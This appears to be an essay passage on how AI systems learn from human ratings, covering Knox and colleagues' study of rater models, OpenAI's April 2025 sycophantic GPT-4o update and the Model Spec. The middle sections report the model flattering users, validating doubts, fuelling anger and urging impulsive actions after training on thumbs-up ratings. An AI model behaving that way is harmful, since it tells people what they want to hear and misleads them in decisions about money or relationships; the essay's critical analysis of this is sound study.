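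Knox and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons of every pair of clips, raters who judge by regret reveal enough to work out the best behaviour, while raters who judge by total reward may not. If every step earned 1 instead of costing 1, the van's best behaviour would be to drive forever and never deliver anything. But the change adds the same amount to any two clips of equal length, so raters who judge by total reward would make the same choices between them. These raters can also fail to reveal which risks are worth taking. A rater who makes no mistakes will prefer a win to a safe result and a safe result to a loss of 10, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. At even odds, gambling on the win is better than the safe result only if the win is worth 11.

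To find out which theory describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught 50 online workers a delivery game in which reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep lost 50, then collected 1,812 of their comparisons. The regret theory gave a typical probability of about 57% to the choice a person made, and the total-reward theory about 54%, both only slightly above the 50% that guessing would give. People's choices depended on where the van ended up as well as on what it had collected, as the regret theory predicts.

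The effect on the van's driving depended on the amount of data. With about 180 comparisons or more, both theories always produced nearly perfect driving, though the regret theory usually did slightly better. With about 90 or fewer, the regret theory produced nearly perfect driving more often. These results understate the gap between the theories, because the researchers corrected for weaknesses in the total-reward theory. They had collected some of the comparisons specifically to improve its results, and without them it produced worse driving than random movement. They also added a fix for tasks that can end early, where it otherwise failed badly. So a poor theory of the rater did little damage once the researchers could correct for its errors, which they could identify because they had set the goal themselves.

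Another weakness appears with language models, where each clip is usually a single answer. If raters judge only the reward in that answer, the discount factor drops out of the formula, so their choices contain no information about how much they care about the future. Raters who judged by regret would take later consequences into account, but they would need to recognise the best available answer. That is much harder when someone wants advice about leaving a marriage than when a van is heading for a sheep.

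### The update that pleased too much

OpenAI ran into a version of this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT‑4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, turned out to be *sycophantic*, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, as well as flattering people, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions within two days and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

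The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI considers this signal useful on the whole, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes that this signal and several other changes, which had each looked good separately, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

This can happen even when no signal is worthless. Suppose a man tells the chatbot that he will put his savings into a friend's restaurant. A frank answer gets 8 from the main signal and 3 from users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering one gets 4 and 9. If user ratings make up 30% of the reward, the frank answer wins by 6.5 to 5.5. If they make up half, the flattering answer wins by 6.5 to 5.5, even though both signals still give the same scores and the users are the same.

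In its first announcement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In effect, it admitted to relying on a mistaken theory of motivation, in which a person's approval of advice as they read it shows what they want from advice.

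OpenAI's testing also failed to catch the problem. The update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it went with the users' response. The user trial measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, so it was unlikely to expose the signal's fault.

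OpenAI had already written down a better theory in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, which discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, called for models to work out the user's goals and give critical feedback where appropriate. But the training rewarded other behavior, and the model learned that instead.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that a single default personality can't suit all of the 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company retired GPT‑4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

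### What OpenAI tells its models to serve

The Model Spec has grown since then and now includes positions on most of the motives that the man with the grudge raised. The October version (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by authority. Fixed rules come first, followed by OpenAI's other instructions, those of the developer who built the application, and those of the user. Guidelines come last, and even a hint from the user can override them. For instance, a user who asks the model to talk like a pirate has implicitly permitted swearing.

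Within the fixed rules, a model should mostly do what it is asked. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. If models followed only the instructions they judged good for society, OpenAI would in effect be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Avoiding sycophancy is one of the defaults, and a model should generally roast a user who asks for it.

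Wellbeing appears in OpenAI's rules mainly as a limit on what the assistant may do. In October 2025 the company added a top-level rule, which users cannot switch off, against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. It also extended its guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania. The latest revision, of 18 August 2026, clarifies, among other things, what kinds of relationship a model may have with teenagers. Another section commits the company to optimising answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". That phrase assumes a distinction between good and bad time that Kleinberg and colleagues' platform couldn't make.

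These rules would settle the man's first request fairly easily, since a model that knew his intentions shouldn't help him attack anyone. A model following them would probably give him the nightly summary of his partner's misfortunes, because he asked for it and it hurts nobody else. The rules would also tend to favour what the woman with the cake asks for in the evening. A later instruction normally overrides a conflicting earlier one from the same person, so a model told in the morning to keep the cupboard locked should open it when she asks at night. The Model Spec does tell models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter. If she had said in the morning that she would ask and that the model should refuse, it would need a theory of her motivation to decide which request expressed her real intent.

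OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how well they do. OpenAI reports broad improvement over time, though judging older models by newer rules slightly inflated it. A model with a perfect score would behave as OpenAI intended, but its users would not necessarily be better off.

### Theory, money or measurement

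Business incentives may explain part of this. Platforms earn more when people stay longer, and a company may find it convenient to believe that people stay because they are happy. But in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, an honest mistake can have the same result. In the example above, a platform that earned money for every item would choose an impulsive appeal of five sixths, where visits are longest and the user gains nothing. A benevolent platform that mistook time for benefit would make the same choice. An observer who saw only the feed couldn't tell which kind of platform had produced it, just as nobody could tell the woman's wants from her planning by watching her eat.

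One way to separate them is to remove the business motive. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a browser add-on that reorders a person's feed purely for that person's benefit. If it could learn only from clicks and viewing time, it would also favour whatever held attention. Another way is to supply better information. If a benevolent platform and a greedy one both learned what each visit was really worth to the user, the benevolent one would cut the impulsive appeal to zero, while the greedy one would leave it unchanged. A greedy platform might even use the information to find out how far it could go before the user quit.

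The Twitter audit doesn't show how much each cause contributed, because Twitter had both a commercial interest in engagement and very little data on what users said they wanted. The GPT‑4o episode is somewhat clearer. A thumbs-up earns a company nothing directly, and OpenAI withdrew a model that its trial users had liked, which a company interested only in usage would have been slower to do. But OpenAI also lists protecting itself from reputational harm among its goals, and a purely commercial company might have withdrawn the model for that reason. Nearly everything known about the causes comes from OpenAI, which has reason to present the episode as an honest mistake rather than the result of a commercial motive. With that caveat, the main causes seem to be the mistaken theory and the missing test. Each made the other worse, because OpenAI would have known to test for flattery if it had had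 a better theory, and a test would have shown that the theory was wrong.

A company could measure the gap by randomly assigning users to different versions of a model, recording their ratings, and asking them a month later whether they were glad of the advice. The two judgements might agree closely for computer code and much less for decisions about money or family, in which case the initial ratings would be a reasonable signal for code but a poor one for those decisions. But a man whom a chatbot had flattered into backing the restaurant might still call the advice good a month later, so the company should also compare outcomes for users of each version, including how many still had their savings.
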